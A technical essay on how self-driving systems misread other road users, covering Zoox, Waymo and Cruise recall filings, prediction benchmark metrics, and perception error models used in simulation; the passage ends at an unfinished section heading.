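A system can also cause harm by reacting to a danger that does not exist. Zoox's *Chronology* covers two such crashes in April 2024, both involving test vehicles with a safety driver on board. On 24 April in Las Vegas, the software braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist next to the vehicle, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit the vehicle from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes approached another Zoox vehicle fast from behind and crossed from its left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcyclist ran into the back of the vehicle. Zoox does not state what the software predicted the vehicle would collide with.

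The danger to people behind depends mostly on how hard the vehicle brakes. Suppose a car and a motorcycle are travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s), with the motorcycle one second, or 13.4 m, behind. The car brakes at 7 m/s² and stops in 12.8 m. If the rider takes 1.5 seconds to react and then also brakes at 7 m/s², the motorcycle needs 20.1 + 12.8 = 32.9 m to stop but has only 13.4 + 12.8 = 26.2 m, so it hits the car at about 22 mph. If the car had braked at 2 m/s² instead, the same response would have kept the motorcycle about 10 m behind it. In both Zoox crashes the motorcyclist was already gaining on the vehicle, which leaves even less room.

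A false alarm is mostly a nuisance if it leads to gentle braking, but it can injure someone if it leads to an emergency stop. Uber suppressed emergency braking for one second to try to prevent such injuries. Making a system slower to brake is a poor way to prevent needless braking unless the system also gets better at telling real threats from false ones.

Needless braking is also easy to overlook in crash statistics. Each Zoox crash was recorded as a motorcycle hitting a car from behind, and people tend to blame the rear vehicle, so the software's role becomes clear only when someone asks why the car braked.

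NHTSA opened an investigation on 10 May 2024. For about ten months, Zoox held to its preliminary view that neither problem was a defect, arguing that the situations were unlikely and the severity was low. It decided to file a recall in March 2025, "in light of NHTSA's position" and to promote transparency. New software had already been running on its test fleet since July 2024 and on its driverless vehicles since November. Zoox told NHTSA that neither problem had occurred again after 28 April 2024. However, temporary containment measures were in force until the new software arrived, so the lack of recurrences before then is not evidence that the software works.

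### A new prediction method and stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until the signals end. In autumn 2025, Waymo vehicles repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Of these filings, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the most informative account of a cause, because the company identifies the change that triggered the problem.

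Waymo's software contained a feature that kept its vehicles from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software could classify a vehicle that was correctly waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The vehicle then drove on to clear the way. According to Waymo, the feature had been present for some time before the release without causing this behaviour.

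The older software had not made this mistake, which occurred in an ordinary situation, with a school bus picking up children. The feature for priority vehicles depended on the predictions it received, and Waymo changed the prediction method without anticipating how the feature would respond. Waymo does not disclose whether the new method predicted that the bus was about to pull away, or what else led the software to conclude that the robotaxi was obstructing someone.

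Waymo says its updated software no longer prioritises clearing the way over remaining stopped for a school bus with active signals. This change to the vehicle's decision-making should prevent this consequence of the error, but Waymo does not report whether it also corrected the prediction method. If the method still overestimates how often a Waymo vehicle is in someone's way, the same error could affect how the vehicle behaves around other priority vehicles.

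Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September 2025, when a vehicle slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed the fix between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule. It knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

### What followed the school-bus fix

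The vehicles continued to pass stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In a letter to Waymo, Austin ISD (2025) complained that five of them had happened after 5 November, when the company had assured the district in writing that software updates were in place. Because the installation ran until 17 November, some of the five may have involved vehicles still running the old software.

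The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), NHTSA official Topka asked the company on 24 November whether it would comply and whether it had an appropriate fix. Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient and kept its service running, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman quotes part of Waymo's defence, that its vehicles have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. The figure could be correct and still not address the district's complaint, because it covers pedestrian crashes of every kind, most of which have nothing to do with school buses.

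By mid-January 2026, the district's count had risen to 24, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). That is five more in about eight weeks, including the Christmas holidays. The weekly rate had probably fallen, but the numbers are small.

One of these later passes had a different immediate cause. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo vehicle that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. It then sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

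The vehicle's query was about what was in front of it, not what the bus was about to do. The November correction made the software keep the vehicle stopped for a school bus with active signals, but it offers little protection once a person has told the system that there are no active signals. A fix for one cause of a bad manoeuvre can work as designed and still leave other causes of the same manoeuvre unaddressed.

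On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix may still have sharply reduced the number of incidents per week, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the period afterwards may have been several times as long.

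Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the total confidential, and quotes Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but doesn't prove that no passes occurred, because a citation requires somebody to record and report the pass. The public record indicates that the fix did not end the behaviour immediately, but it does not show whether the original misreading caused any of the later passes.

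### Police hand signals

In November 2026, Waymo filed a recall over another failure to stay stopped. Its vehicles stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled them to, but could then enter the intersection without permission. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. A Chinese news report, *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (界面新闻, 2026), adds that the affected software predates an update of 17 September 2026. The second recall that day concerned closed freeway lanes, not misread intentions.

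An officer's hand signal differs from most cues to intention because it is an instruction to the driver. The vehicle has to recognise the gesture and then treat it as binding until the officer releases it, even if the officer turns away to deal with other traffic. Waymo's vehicles recognised the gestures but did not always treat them as binding. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, asks what happens if the car loses sight of the officer, which would be a perception failure. If the car instead took a wave meant for another driver as meant for itself, it would have perceived the person correctly but misread their intention. The published descriptions of the recall do not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

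### Perception errors and misread behaviour

The table sorts the six filings by the cause of the system's error. An error counts as misread behaviour if, according to the company, the software judged a road user's type, position and motion roughly correctly but mispredicted what they would do next.

| Incident | What misled the system | Kind of error | Vehicles covered | Fix installed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
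| Cruise, June 2022 | A driver breaking lane and speed rules | Misread behaviour | 80 | 6 July 2022 |
| Cruise, March 2023 | A hidden front section, after a software change | Between the two | 300 | 25 March 2023 |
| Waymo, December 2023 | A vehicle body at an unusual angle | Probably misread behaviour | 444 | 12 January 2024 |
| Zoox, April 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Not given in the chronology | 7 November 2024 |
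| Zoox, April 2025 | A driver's hesitation | Misread behaviour | 270 | 17 April 2025 |
| Waymo, autumn 2025 | A change in the company's own software | Misread behaviour | 3,067 | 17 November 2025 |

The bus crash is hard to classify as a perception or a prediction error. Cruise calls it a prediction problem, but if engineers reran the predictor with the true position and speed of the bus's hidden front section, it would probably forecast a slowing bus. By that test the error was in perception, which includes keeping track of objects that drop out of view. The disagreement is partly about where perception ends and prediction begins, which companies decide differently.

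The cause in the pickup case is less certain than the table suggests. Waymo mentions no perception error, but the software could easily misjudge the heading of a vehicle that faces backwards at an angle, and that would also produce a wrong forecast. In the first Zoox crash, the software braked for a real cyclist. It may have placed the cyclist too close or wrongly expected the cyclist to swerve, and Zoox's one-sentence description fits either explanation.

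Misread behaviour is the most common entry in the table, but the filings were selected because they involve a misjudged agent. Companies report failures of pure perception separately, so the table doesn't show that perception is the smaller problem. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes one such perception failure. The rider of an electric scooter hit a stationary robotaxi in San Francisco and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then began to move again, though it did not touch the rider. Zoox found that its vehicles, when stationary or moving very slowly, could stop detecting a person lying right next to them.

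The six cases also show that "novel behaviour" covers several different things. The speeding driver broke a rule, while the creeping driver did something common and legal but ambiguous. No one was driving the towed pickup, which moved strangely for mechanical reasons. More recordings of ordinary traffic would probably help most with the creeping car, because such cars are common. They would help much less with a pickup towed backwards at an angle, which a fleet might not meet again for years. The school bus case required only a check on how the rest of the software would use the new predictions, not new data about buses.

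### Why the filings give no failure rates

Cruise's filing on the speeding car is the only one of the six with a denominator. It reports one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic. With a single event, the true rate is very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 22,000 turns to one in 4.9 million. The denominator is also too broad, because most of those turns presumably involved no speeding car in a turning lane. Cruise doesn't report how many did, but if it was 100, the software failed in 1% of them.

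The school-bus figures have the same problem. In the document that opened its investigation, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that rate, the 12 citations in just over seven weeks come to one per 1.2 million miles. This doesn't show how often the vehicles were cited when they met a stopped school bus. That rate would be one in 100 if the fleet met 1,200 stopped buses in that time, and one in 10,000 if it met 120,000.

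The filings are also an incomplete record of errors. Crashes prompted five of the six, and the sixth, from Waymo, followed a run of citations. A vehicle travelling at 25 mph could make the error that Zoox reported, misjudging a creeping car, but stop in time, and nobody would have to file anything. The companies also write the accounts themselves and have an obvious interest in using words such as "rare" and "anomalous". The school-bus recall has the most outside evidence because Austin's buses carry cameras, and that evidence made the problem look larger and more persistent than the filing did.

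A week before the school-bus recall, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). It also asked for video of each incident, synchronised with the paths that the software had planned for the vehicle and predicted for other road users. Waymo's recall filing contains neither the encounter counts nor the video. The counts would allow investigators to calculate a violation rate, and the video would help them work out whether perception, prediction or planning had failed.

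## Offline tests of prediction on real perception output

Recorded drives show what every agent did next, so researchers can run a predictor on thousands of scenes and measure its error in each one. Unlike recall filings, the recordings include scenes in which nothing went wrong, so researchers can estimate how often errors occur. Most published scores overstate how well predictors would perform on the road, however, because the benchmarks use much cleaner tracks than a vehicle produces there.

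*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that the developers of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset made its tracks with an offboard system, which processes a recording after the drive. Such software doesn't have to run in real time and can use later scans as well as earlier ones, so it can fill in the path of a car that disappears behind a truck and comes out the other side. Software on a moving vehicle has to guess where the hidden car is. The developers wanted predictors to focus on how agents move and interact rather than on perception noise. They had a good reason, since some earlier datasets used onboard tracks, errors included, as the correct answers.

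Scoring a forecast requires an accurate record of what happened next, but the scores become unrealistic because the predictor also receives an accurate record of the past. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues criticise prediction benchmarks in general for assuming noise-free input.

### Displacement error and miss rate

Let dₜ be the distance between an agent's predicted and true positions at future step t. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of dₜ over all T steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is d_T. If the predictor outputs K paths, minADE and minFDE are the ADE and FDE of the best one. The miss rate is the share of forecasts whose minFDE exceeds a threshold, often a few metres.

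Suppose the oncoming car at the intersection drives straight on at 10 m/s, and a benchmark scores three forecasts once a second for three seconds.

| Forecast | Error at 1 s | Error at 2 s | Error at 3 s | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on, at 11 m/s | 1.0 m | 2.0 m | 3.0 m | 2.0 m | 3.0 m |
| At 10 m/s, heading wrong by 5° | 0.9 m | 1.7 m | 2.6 m | 1.7 m | 2.6 m |
| Slowing to yield | 1.0 m | 5.0 m | 12.0 m | 6.0 m | 12.0 m |

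The forecast with the wrong heading scores better than the one with the wrong speed, even though it places the car most of a lane to the side and could make the car seem to be turning off. In displacement error, a metre sideways counts the same as a metre along the road.

Now suppose the predictor outputs two paths, with a 10% probability of driving straight on at 11 m/s and a 90% probability of yielding. Its minADE is 2.0 m, its minFDE is 3.0 m, and the prediction does not count as a miss at a 4 m threshold. Reversing the probabilities would not change these scores, but a planner that uses the probabilities might turn in front of the car when yielding has a probability of 90% and wait when it has a probability of 10%. Some benchmarks add a penalty for giving the best path a low probability.

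Real perception can also distort the average error, because displacement error can't be calculated for an agent that the detector missed. If a system forecasts an easy agent with an error of 1 m and a hard one with an error of 5 m, its average is 3 m. If it fails to detect the hard agent, its average improves to 1 m. *Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection* (Peri, Luiten and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated a related weakness in earlier tests, which scored only a system's most confident detections, up to a fixed share of all objects. Because more than 60% of the cars in the nuScenes dataset are parked, a trivial program that ranked stationary cars first and predicted that they would stay put beat all the earlier methods.

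Peri and colleagues proposed forecasting average precision instead. A forecast counts as correct only if the detected position is close to a real agent now and the predicted position is close to that agent at the end of the forecast period. Ranking the forecasts by confidence gives a curve of precision (the share of forecasts that are correct) against recall (the share of real agents correctly forecast). Averaging the area under this curve over object classes gives mAPf, which runs from 0 to 1. It falls when the system misses an agent, detects one that isn't there or forecasts one badly.

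### How much real perception costs

*Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Trabelsi, Beveridge and Blanchard, 2021) reports an early test on 1,118 hours of Lyft driving data. It compared two predictors that used tracks with one that received agents' positions at each past moment but no information linking the positions of the same agent. With perfect tracks, the better track-based model had an average displacement error (ADE) of 1.328 m over five seconds, compared with 1.379 m for the track-free model. With tracks from a tracker that had won a nuScenes competition, the track-based model's ADE rose to 1.478 m and its final displacement error (FDE) rose from 2.556 to 3.013 m. The track-free model's error did not change, so it was more accurate than the track-based model in this setting.

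That experiment replaced only the tracking, not the detected positions. Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs*, replaced both on nuScenes, using seven combinations of detector and tracker. They tested two predictors trained on clean data, LaPred and AgentFormer, and counted only moving vehicles. A detection had to be within 2 m of the real vehicle, and the best forecast had to end within 4 m of the vehicle's actual position.

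| Input to the predictor | LaPred mAPf | LaPred minFDE | LaPred miss rate | AgentFormer mAPf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positions and identities | 0.757 | 2.32 m | 11.5% | 0.343 |
| True positions, real tracker | 0.730 | 2.51 m | 12.5% | 0.317 |
| VoxelNext (lidar) | 0.317 | 2.91 m | 16.6% | 0.096 |
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 0.285 | 2.82 m | 15.1% | 0.112 |
| UniAD's detector and tracker (cameras) | 0.180 | 3.42 m | 16.9% | 0.069 |

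Even with the best input for each predictor, mAPf fell by 58% for LaPred and 67% for AgentFormer. With the same input, LaPred's minFDE rose by only about a quarter and its miss rate by five percentage points. Displacement error and miss rate changed less because they cover only the vehicles that perception found, so the displacement scores alone make real perception look like a modest handicap. VoxelNext missed more than 5,000 objects in this test, which caused most of the drop in mAPf.

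These figures are three years old. Detectors have improved since then, and robotaxi companies have better sensors than the nuScenes vehicles, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current robotaxis. The companies don't publish comparable tests. The reason the measures disagree still applies to any detector that misses agents.

### Which errors hurt most

Xu, Chambon and colleagues also added errors to clean tracks, one type at a time. Shifting an agent's past positions by up to 2 m did the most harm, and swapping its identity with that of a nearby agent did less. They left out agents that were undetected at the moment of the forecast, because the forecast is then certain to fail. Missing an agent at that moment is therefore the worst of the three errors.

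Trabelsi and colleagues' results make swapped identities look more serious. When they added swaps artificially, the track-based models became worse than the track-free one once more than about 0.8% of tracks contained a swap. With one momentary swap in 1% of tracks, the ADE of one model rose from 1.345 to 1.485 m. If the other tracks were unaffected, the error on each swapped track must have risen by about 14 m on average. Such a large increase is plausible because the data has ten time steps a second, so if a track jumps to a car 4 m away for a single step, the agent appears to move at 40 m/s.

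The two studies can both be right, because a swap can ruin the forecast for the agent concerned but swaps were rare in the nuScenes test. The real detectors and trackers there produced between 2 and 79 swaps and missed thousands of objects. Swaps probably matter more in crowds. For fast-moving agents with a neighbour within 4 m, Trabelsi and colleagues' track-based model had an ADE of 2.181 m with the real tracker, compared with 2.056 m for the track-free model. With perfect tracks, the track-based model had its largest advantage in these crowded scenes.

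Newer predictors seem to depend less on correct identities. *SHARP* (2026) describes a predictor that carries information about each agent from one moment to the next. It still worked well after its developers deleted some of the links between an agent's past and present and added false links between unrelated agents, partly because it can fall back on the agents' positions. *HiMAP* (2026) does not use tracking. On Argoverse 2, another public driving dataset, it came close to the best track-based methods and did much better than other predictors that had to work without tracks. These results support the ranking from 2023, since a predictor can partly reconstruct identities from accurate positions but can't recover a missing position from correct identities.

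Passing on the tracker's uncertainty also helps. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (2026) estimates how reliable each past position is and gives that estimate to the predictor, instead of trying to clean the track. On real tracker output from two sets of video, this reduced displacement error and made the predicted probabilities more reliable. The test covered pedestrians seen by surveillance cameras, so it is only indirect evidence about moving vehicles.

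Many robustness tests still use artificial noise. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026) uses a version of Argoverse 2 with added noise, and also considers errors in the radio messages that vehicles exchange with each other and with roadside equipment (V2X). Artificial noise lets researchers vary one error at a time, but real errors tend to occur together. For example, a half-hidden cyclist is more likely to be missed, misplaced and confused with a neighbour all at once. A predictor that copes with each error separately may not cope with the combination.

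Benchmarks also usually supply a perfect map. When Xu, Chambon and colleagues gave LaPred a map that software had drawn from the vehicle's own sensors, its mAPf fell from 0.760 to 0.302, even though the tracks were perfect. Retraining with such maps raised it only to 0.499. Robotaxi companies generally survey their streets in advance, so this loss matters more for vehicles meant to drive anywhere.

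### Whether end-to-end systems lose less

Xu, Chambon and colleagues compared two end-to-end systems, ViP3D and UniAD, with conventional predictors given the same detections and tracks. End-to-end systems should in principle cope better with perception errors, because their predictors train on imperfect perception from the start. ViP3D scored well below LaPred, with an mAPf of 0.034 against 0.113. UniAD also had a lower mAPf than LaPred, at 0.117 against 0.143, but its minFDE was better, at 3.26 m against 4.21 m. In a separate comparison with five predicted paths instead of six, UniAD had a higher mAPf than AgentFormer, at 0.094 against 0.069.

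Neither end-to-end system made much use of the map. Replacing UniAD's map with a blank one reduced its mAPf only from 0.117 to 0.112, and ViP3D's score barely changed. When a noisy track points the wrong way, a predictor that makes little use of lane information has little else with which to correct its forecast.

A modular system also won the 2024 Argoverse 2 challenge for forecasting from raw sensor data. *Valeo4Cast* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2024) trained its predictor on the output of its own detector and tracker. It scored 63.8 out of 100, against 50.5 for the runner-up, although the runner-up had the better detector (43 against 31 on the challenge's detection score) and the better tracker. Better perception scores therefore don't guarantee better forecasts. At the end of that year, *PPT* (2024) still described end-to-end forecasters as weaker than modular ones.

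The evidence so far does not support the claim that end-to-end systems lose less, but it covers only a few systems from 2023 and 2024. It is also based on forecasts of other agents, which for UniAD are a step towards the plan. UniAD could forecast worse than a modular system and still drive better if its planner uses information that the forecasts leave out. Monolithic systems produce no forecasts, so they can't be compared this way.

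### Lower error does not reliably mean better driving

These results matter for driving only if lower prediction error leads to better driving. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* by connecting eight predictors to two planners in a simulator and scoring the driving on safety, efficiency and comfort. Across the eight predictors, ADE had no significant correlation with the quality of the driving. A difference between real and simulated traffic can't explain this, because they measured ADE on recordings from the same simulator.

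ADE measured while the predictor was in use correlated strongly with driving quality. Tran and colleagues attribute the difference to a dynamics gap. A predictor affects how the ego vehicle drives, and therefore how other agents respond and what the predictor has to forecast. A recording contains only the responses to the original driver. The researchers calculated that the dynamics gap accounted for 77.0% of the mismatch with the simpler planner and 70.3% with the more sophisticated one.

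Computing time also mattered. When the simulator ran in real time, the predictor that assumes constant velocity, which takes about a millisecond, had the best driving score (0.753). HiVT, a neural network that takes 24 milliseconds, scored 0.616. With thirty times as long to compute, HiVT reached 0.753, but constant velocity was still slightly ahead at 0.761. These results don't establish that simple predictors are better on real roads, because the simulated drivers follow a motion model that may be easier to extrapolate than real people, and eight predictors are a small sample. They do show that a forecast can be too late to be useful, which ordinary ADE doesn't measure.

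In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) found that larger prediction errors went with better driving. They ran three newer predictors, MTR, AutoBot and Wayformer, with one planner in 9,059 scenarios from nuScenes and, for each predictor, compared its error with the driving score across scenarios. The correlations were 0.34 to 0.42 for ADE and FDE.

Traffic speed may explain why larger forecast errors went with better driving scores, since it is hard to believe that bad forecasts improve driving. In slow traffic, agents cover little ground, so forecast errors are small in metres, but the ego vehicle scores poorly because it makes little progress and keeps stopping and starting. On an open road, forecast errors are larger and the ego vehicle scores better. The separate scores fit this explanation, since larger errors went with greater efficiency and less jerk, while the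 correlation between ADE and collisions was close to zero (−0.02 to −0.12). The near-zero correlation is more worrying, because preventing collisions is the main reason to predict other agents.

Da and colleagues propose combining accuracy with diversity, meaning how widely the predicted paths spread out. A classifier estimates the probability P that a scene is critical, and the score is P × diversity − (1 − P) × ADE. The reasoning is that a predictor should be accurate in quiet scenes but cover everything other agents might do in dangerous ones. The score correlated positively with driving quality for all three predictors, as expected, but the correlations were only 0.18 to 0.27. A predictor could also raise its score by scattering paths at random. Da and colleagues suggest limiting the spread to how far an agent could physically travel.

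### When plans close to human driving end in collisions

Displacement error has a similar weakness when researchers use it to compare the ego vehicle's own plans with human driving. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, tested an end-to-end policy called VaVAM in a simulator built from real recordings. The median distance between its plans and the human path was 1.2 m in episodes that ended in a collision and 2.0 m in episodes that it completed.

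Closeness to the human path probably didn't cause the collisions, which may be more common in slow, crowded scenes where there is less room to deviate from that path. But the figures show that distance from human driving can't be used as a simple measure of safety.

Zhang and colleagues then got stronger evidence by changing the plans directly. They kept each plan's endpoint and smoothed the points in between, 44% of which had broken a limit on acceleration, jerk or turning. This changed the ADE by 3 cm on average and left the FDE unchanged, but the closed-loop driving score rose from 23.1 to 39.6 out of 100. UniAD's score rose from 27.8 to 37.3, even though its smoothed plans were 3 cm further from the human path.

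ADE didn't reveal the problem because it measures the error at each point separately. Suppose a plan has a point every half second, alternately 0.3 m to the left and right of the human path. Its ADE is only 0.3 m, but to follow it the vehicle would need sideways accelerations of about 4.8 m/s², about half of gravity, switching direction at every point. Forecasts of other agents can have the same fault. No controller has to follow those forecasts, so the harm would come from a planner reacting to a swerve that isn't going to happen.

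### Errors that change a decision

Much of a driving scene has no bearing on what the ego vehicle should do, so an obvious remedy is to count only the errors that matter to its decision. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, call this measure decision-relevant prediction error and test it in a small grid game unrelated to driving. An agent must collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve numbers that describe the game matter for this task, such as the positions of the agent and the key. The other six are distractions, such as a colour and a wandering object.

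The measure gives each of the twelve numbers a weight wⱼ, based on how much the best achievable result would change if number j were altered. The weights add up to 1, and distractions get a weight of 0. The error is the average over future steps of Σ wⱼ(ŝⱼ − sⱼ)², where ŝⱼ is the predicted value and sⱼ the true one. Giving all twelve numbers equal weight produces the ordinary total error.

One model reached the goal in 97% of games and another in 37%, although their total errors differed by only 1%. The.successful model's errors were all in the distractions. Across 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of −0.25 with success, compared with −0.84 for decision-relevant error. When the researchers changed the task so that the colour determined which goal was safe, the ranking of the models reversed, although their total errors stayed the same.

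The experiment's result is partly built into its design, because the planner reads only the six relevant numbers and errors in the others could not have affected it. The experiment is therefore better at showing how total error can mislead than how often it does. The measure also worked less well for rare but critical events, and weights estimated from a learned model, without knowledge of the true ones, gave a negative result.

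An object's relevance depends on the manoeuvre, since an oncoming car matters far more to a left turn than to driving straight on. Engineers have to estimate how much weight each perception error deserves, usually with a planner. Tran and colleagues describe a measure that scores a detection error by how much it changes the ego vehicle's plan. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) uses a related idea to guide perception, by testing how the planner would respond to hypothetical objects. Using a planner to judge errors risks circularity. If the planner wrongly ignores cyclists, errors about cyclists won't change its plan, so they will score as harmless.

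In simulations by Tran and colleagues, counting only errors about agents that might affect the ego vehicle's plan improved the correlation between prediction accuracy and driving quality by 0.17 with the simpler planner and 0.20 with the other. Measuring the error during driving improved it by 0.77 and 1.16. These results suggest that selecting relevant errors helps, but doesn't replace testing in which other agents can respond to the ego vehicle.

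### The untested combination

Offline tests are best at tracing a bad forecast to its cause, because researchers can rerun a scene with only the tracker changed, which no road test can do. They are also inexpensive to run on thousands of scenes. A large drop in a predictor's score on real perception output is good evidence that it is fragile. Safety is harder to infer from a small drop, especially if the score leaves out missed agents.

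An offline test can't show whether a bad forecast would have led to a crash, because the ego vehicle might have had time to correct it or the other driver might have braked. Among the main studies, Xu, Chambon and colleagues used real perception but no planner, while Tran and colleagues gave their planners perfect perception. Each paper names the missing part as future work. Testing planners with realistic perception errors requires a closed-loop test, and researchers can generate those errors with a perception error model.

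## Simulated driving with perception errors added

A perception error model gives a simulated vehicle faulty information without simulating a camera or lidar. It takes the simulator's record of where every road user is and distorts it into the kind of object list a real detector might produce. The other drivers behave normally, so if the ego vehicle crashes more often than it does with perfect information, the added errors are the likely cause.

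Most closed-loop benchmarks don't add perception errors. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) notes that the leading planners on nuPlan, a widely used benchmark built from recorded drives, all work from true object positions, so their scores don't measure how well they drive when the vehicle fails to detect a cyclist.

### Building an error model from detector logs

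*Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) represents the perceived object list as W + E, where W is the true state of the world and E is the error. The vehicle's response is then DP(W + E), where DP is the driving policy. An error model draws E at random with realistic statistics. Those statistics should depend on an object's position relative to the sensors and on conditions such as fog or darkness. They should also describe how errors develop over time.

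Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, built such a model from the output of BEVFusion, a detector that combines cameras and lidar. They first ran the detector on labelled nuScenes scenes outside its training data, since a detector makes unrealistically few mistakes on scenes it was trained on. They then matched each real object to a detection, or recorded a miss if there was none.

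The matched pairs became training data for a small neural network. For each object i, the network receives a description xᵢ: the object's position, size, heading and class, and how much of it other objects hide. It outputs a probability of detection and a distribution for the detected position. Training maximises

Σᵢ [log p(dᵢ | xᵢ) + dᵢ log p(zᵢ | xᵢ)],

where dᵢ is 1 if the detector found the object and 0 if it did not, and zᵢ is the position it reported. The second term drops out for missed objects, which have no reported position. For the position, the researchers chose a Student t distribution, which treats an occasional large error as less surprising than a normal distribution does. They kept back a tenth of the scenes as a check, and on those scenes the model's detection scores were reasonably close to the real detector's.

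In the simulator, the perception error model alters the true state before it reaches the rest of the driving system. At each step, the software calculates how much of each car is hidden, runs the network to get probabilities, and samples an outcome from them. The car is either left out of the list for that step or placed slightly out of position. The tracker and planner receive the altered list, the ego vehicle moves, and the cycle repeats. This takes little compute because the simulator doesn't render images.

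A model of this design has two gaps. It starts from real objects, so it can't produce a phantom. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) points out the same limitation in several earlier models. It also draws each frame's errors without reference to those in the previous frame, although misses still cluster somewhat because a half-hidden car usually stays half-hidden. Other researchers have used data from production vehicles to fit models whose errors depend on earlier frames.

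### Why lasting errors do more harm

Suppose a detector scans ten times a second and misses the oncoming car in 20% of scans, and the tracker deletes any track that goes ten scans without a detection. If the misses are independent, the chance that a run of ten or more begins at a given scan is 0.8 × 0.2¹⁰, or about 8 in 100 million, so the system would lose the car about once in two weeks of continuous driving. If the detector still misses 20% of scans but the misses come in spells lasting two seconds on average, the chance that a spell reaches ten scans is 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63, and the system would lose the car about every 16 seconds.

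When a tracker averages ten scans, independent position errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 m shrink to 0.5/√10 ≈ 0.16 m, but a constant offset of 0.5 m remains 0.5 m. An offset that grows is worse for judging intentions. If it grows by a metre over one second, the observed car's measured speed is wrong by 1 m/s, and smoothing won't help because the error looks exactly like real motion.

In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for linear controllers, whose commands are proportional to the measured error. They combine random measurement noise with detection that switches on and off. Their condition for stability (the average squared error stays bounded) includes the switching rates but not the noise. Noise only affects how large the remaining error can be.

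Suppose a vehicle is following another car and fails to detect it 20% of the time. Suppose also that the vehicle's distance error shrinks at a rate of 1 per second while it detects the car and grows at 0.5 per second while it does not. With these invented rates, the condition holds only if gaps in detection average less than 0.875 seconds.

Piazzoni and colleagues had seen the same pattern in simulation in 2020. They bypassed the perception software of the Apollo 3.5 driving system and fed it object lists from hand-made error models. In one set of tests, Apollo followed a car to a red light while detection of that car switched on and off. Raising the share of time that Apollo detected the car reduced collisions only until that share reached about 75%. The length of the longest gap in detection mattered much more, and Apollo could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps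 were short.

When a pedestrian crossed the road, however, random position errors of up to 12% of the distance and 1.5 degrees of angle made no major difference to safety. The researchers then gave Apollo a perfect detection in every frame but sometimes made it treat the pedestrian as a new object. As the chance of this approached 50% per frame, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, and it did not predict the crossing or brake. The researchers compare this failure to the Tempe crash.

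Brief, frequent losses were therefore nearly harmless in the first test but dangerous in the second. In the first, the car ahead was already in Apollo's path, so its position was enough to justify braking. In the second, the pedestrian was still outside the path, and Apollo needed an unbroken track to tell where the pedestrian was going. A single-frame error can have a lasting effect if it erases the history needed to judge intention.

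These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the error models were not based on a real detector, Apollo has changed greatly since version 3.5, and that version's planner used optimisation instead of a learned policy.

### Six kinds of error at one intersection

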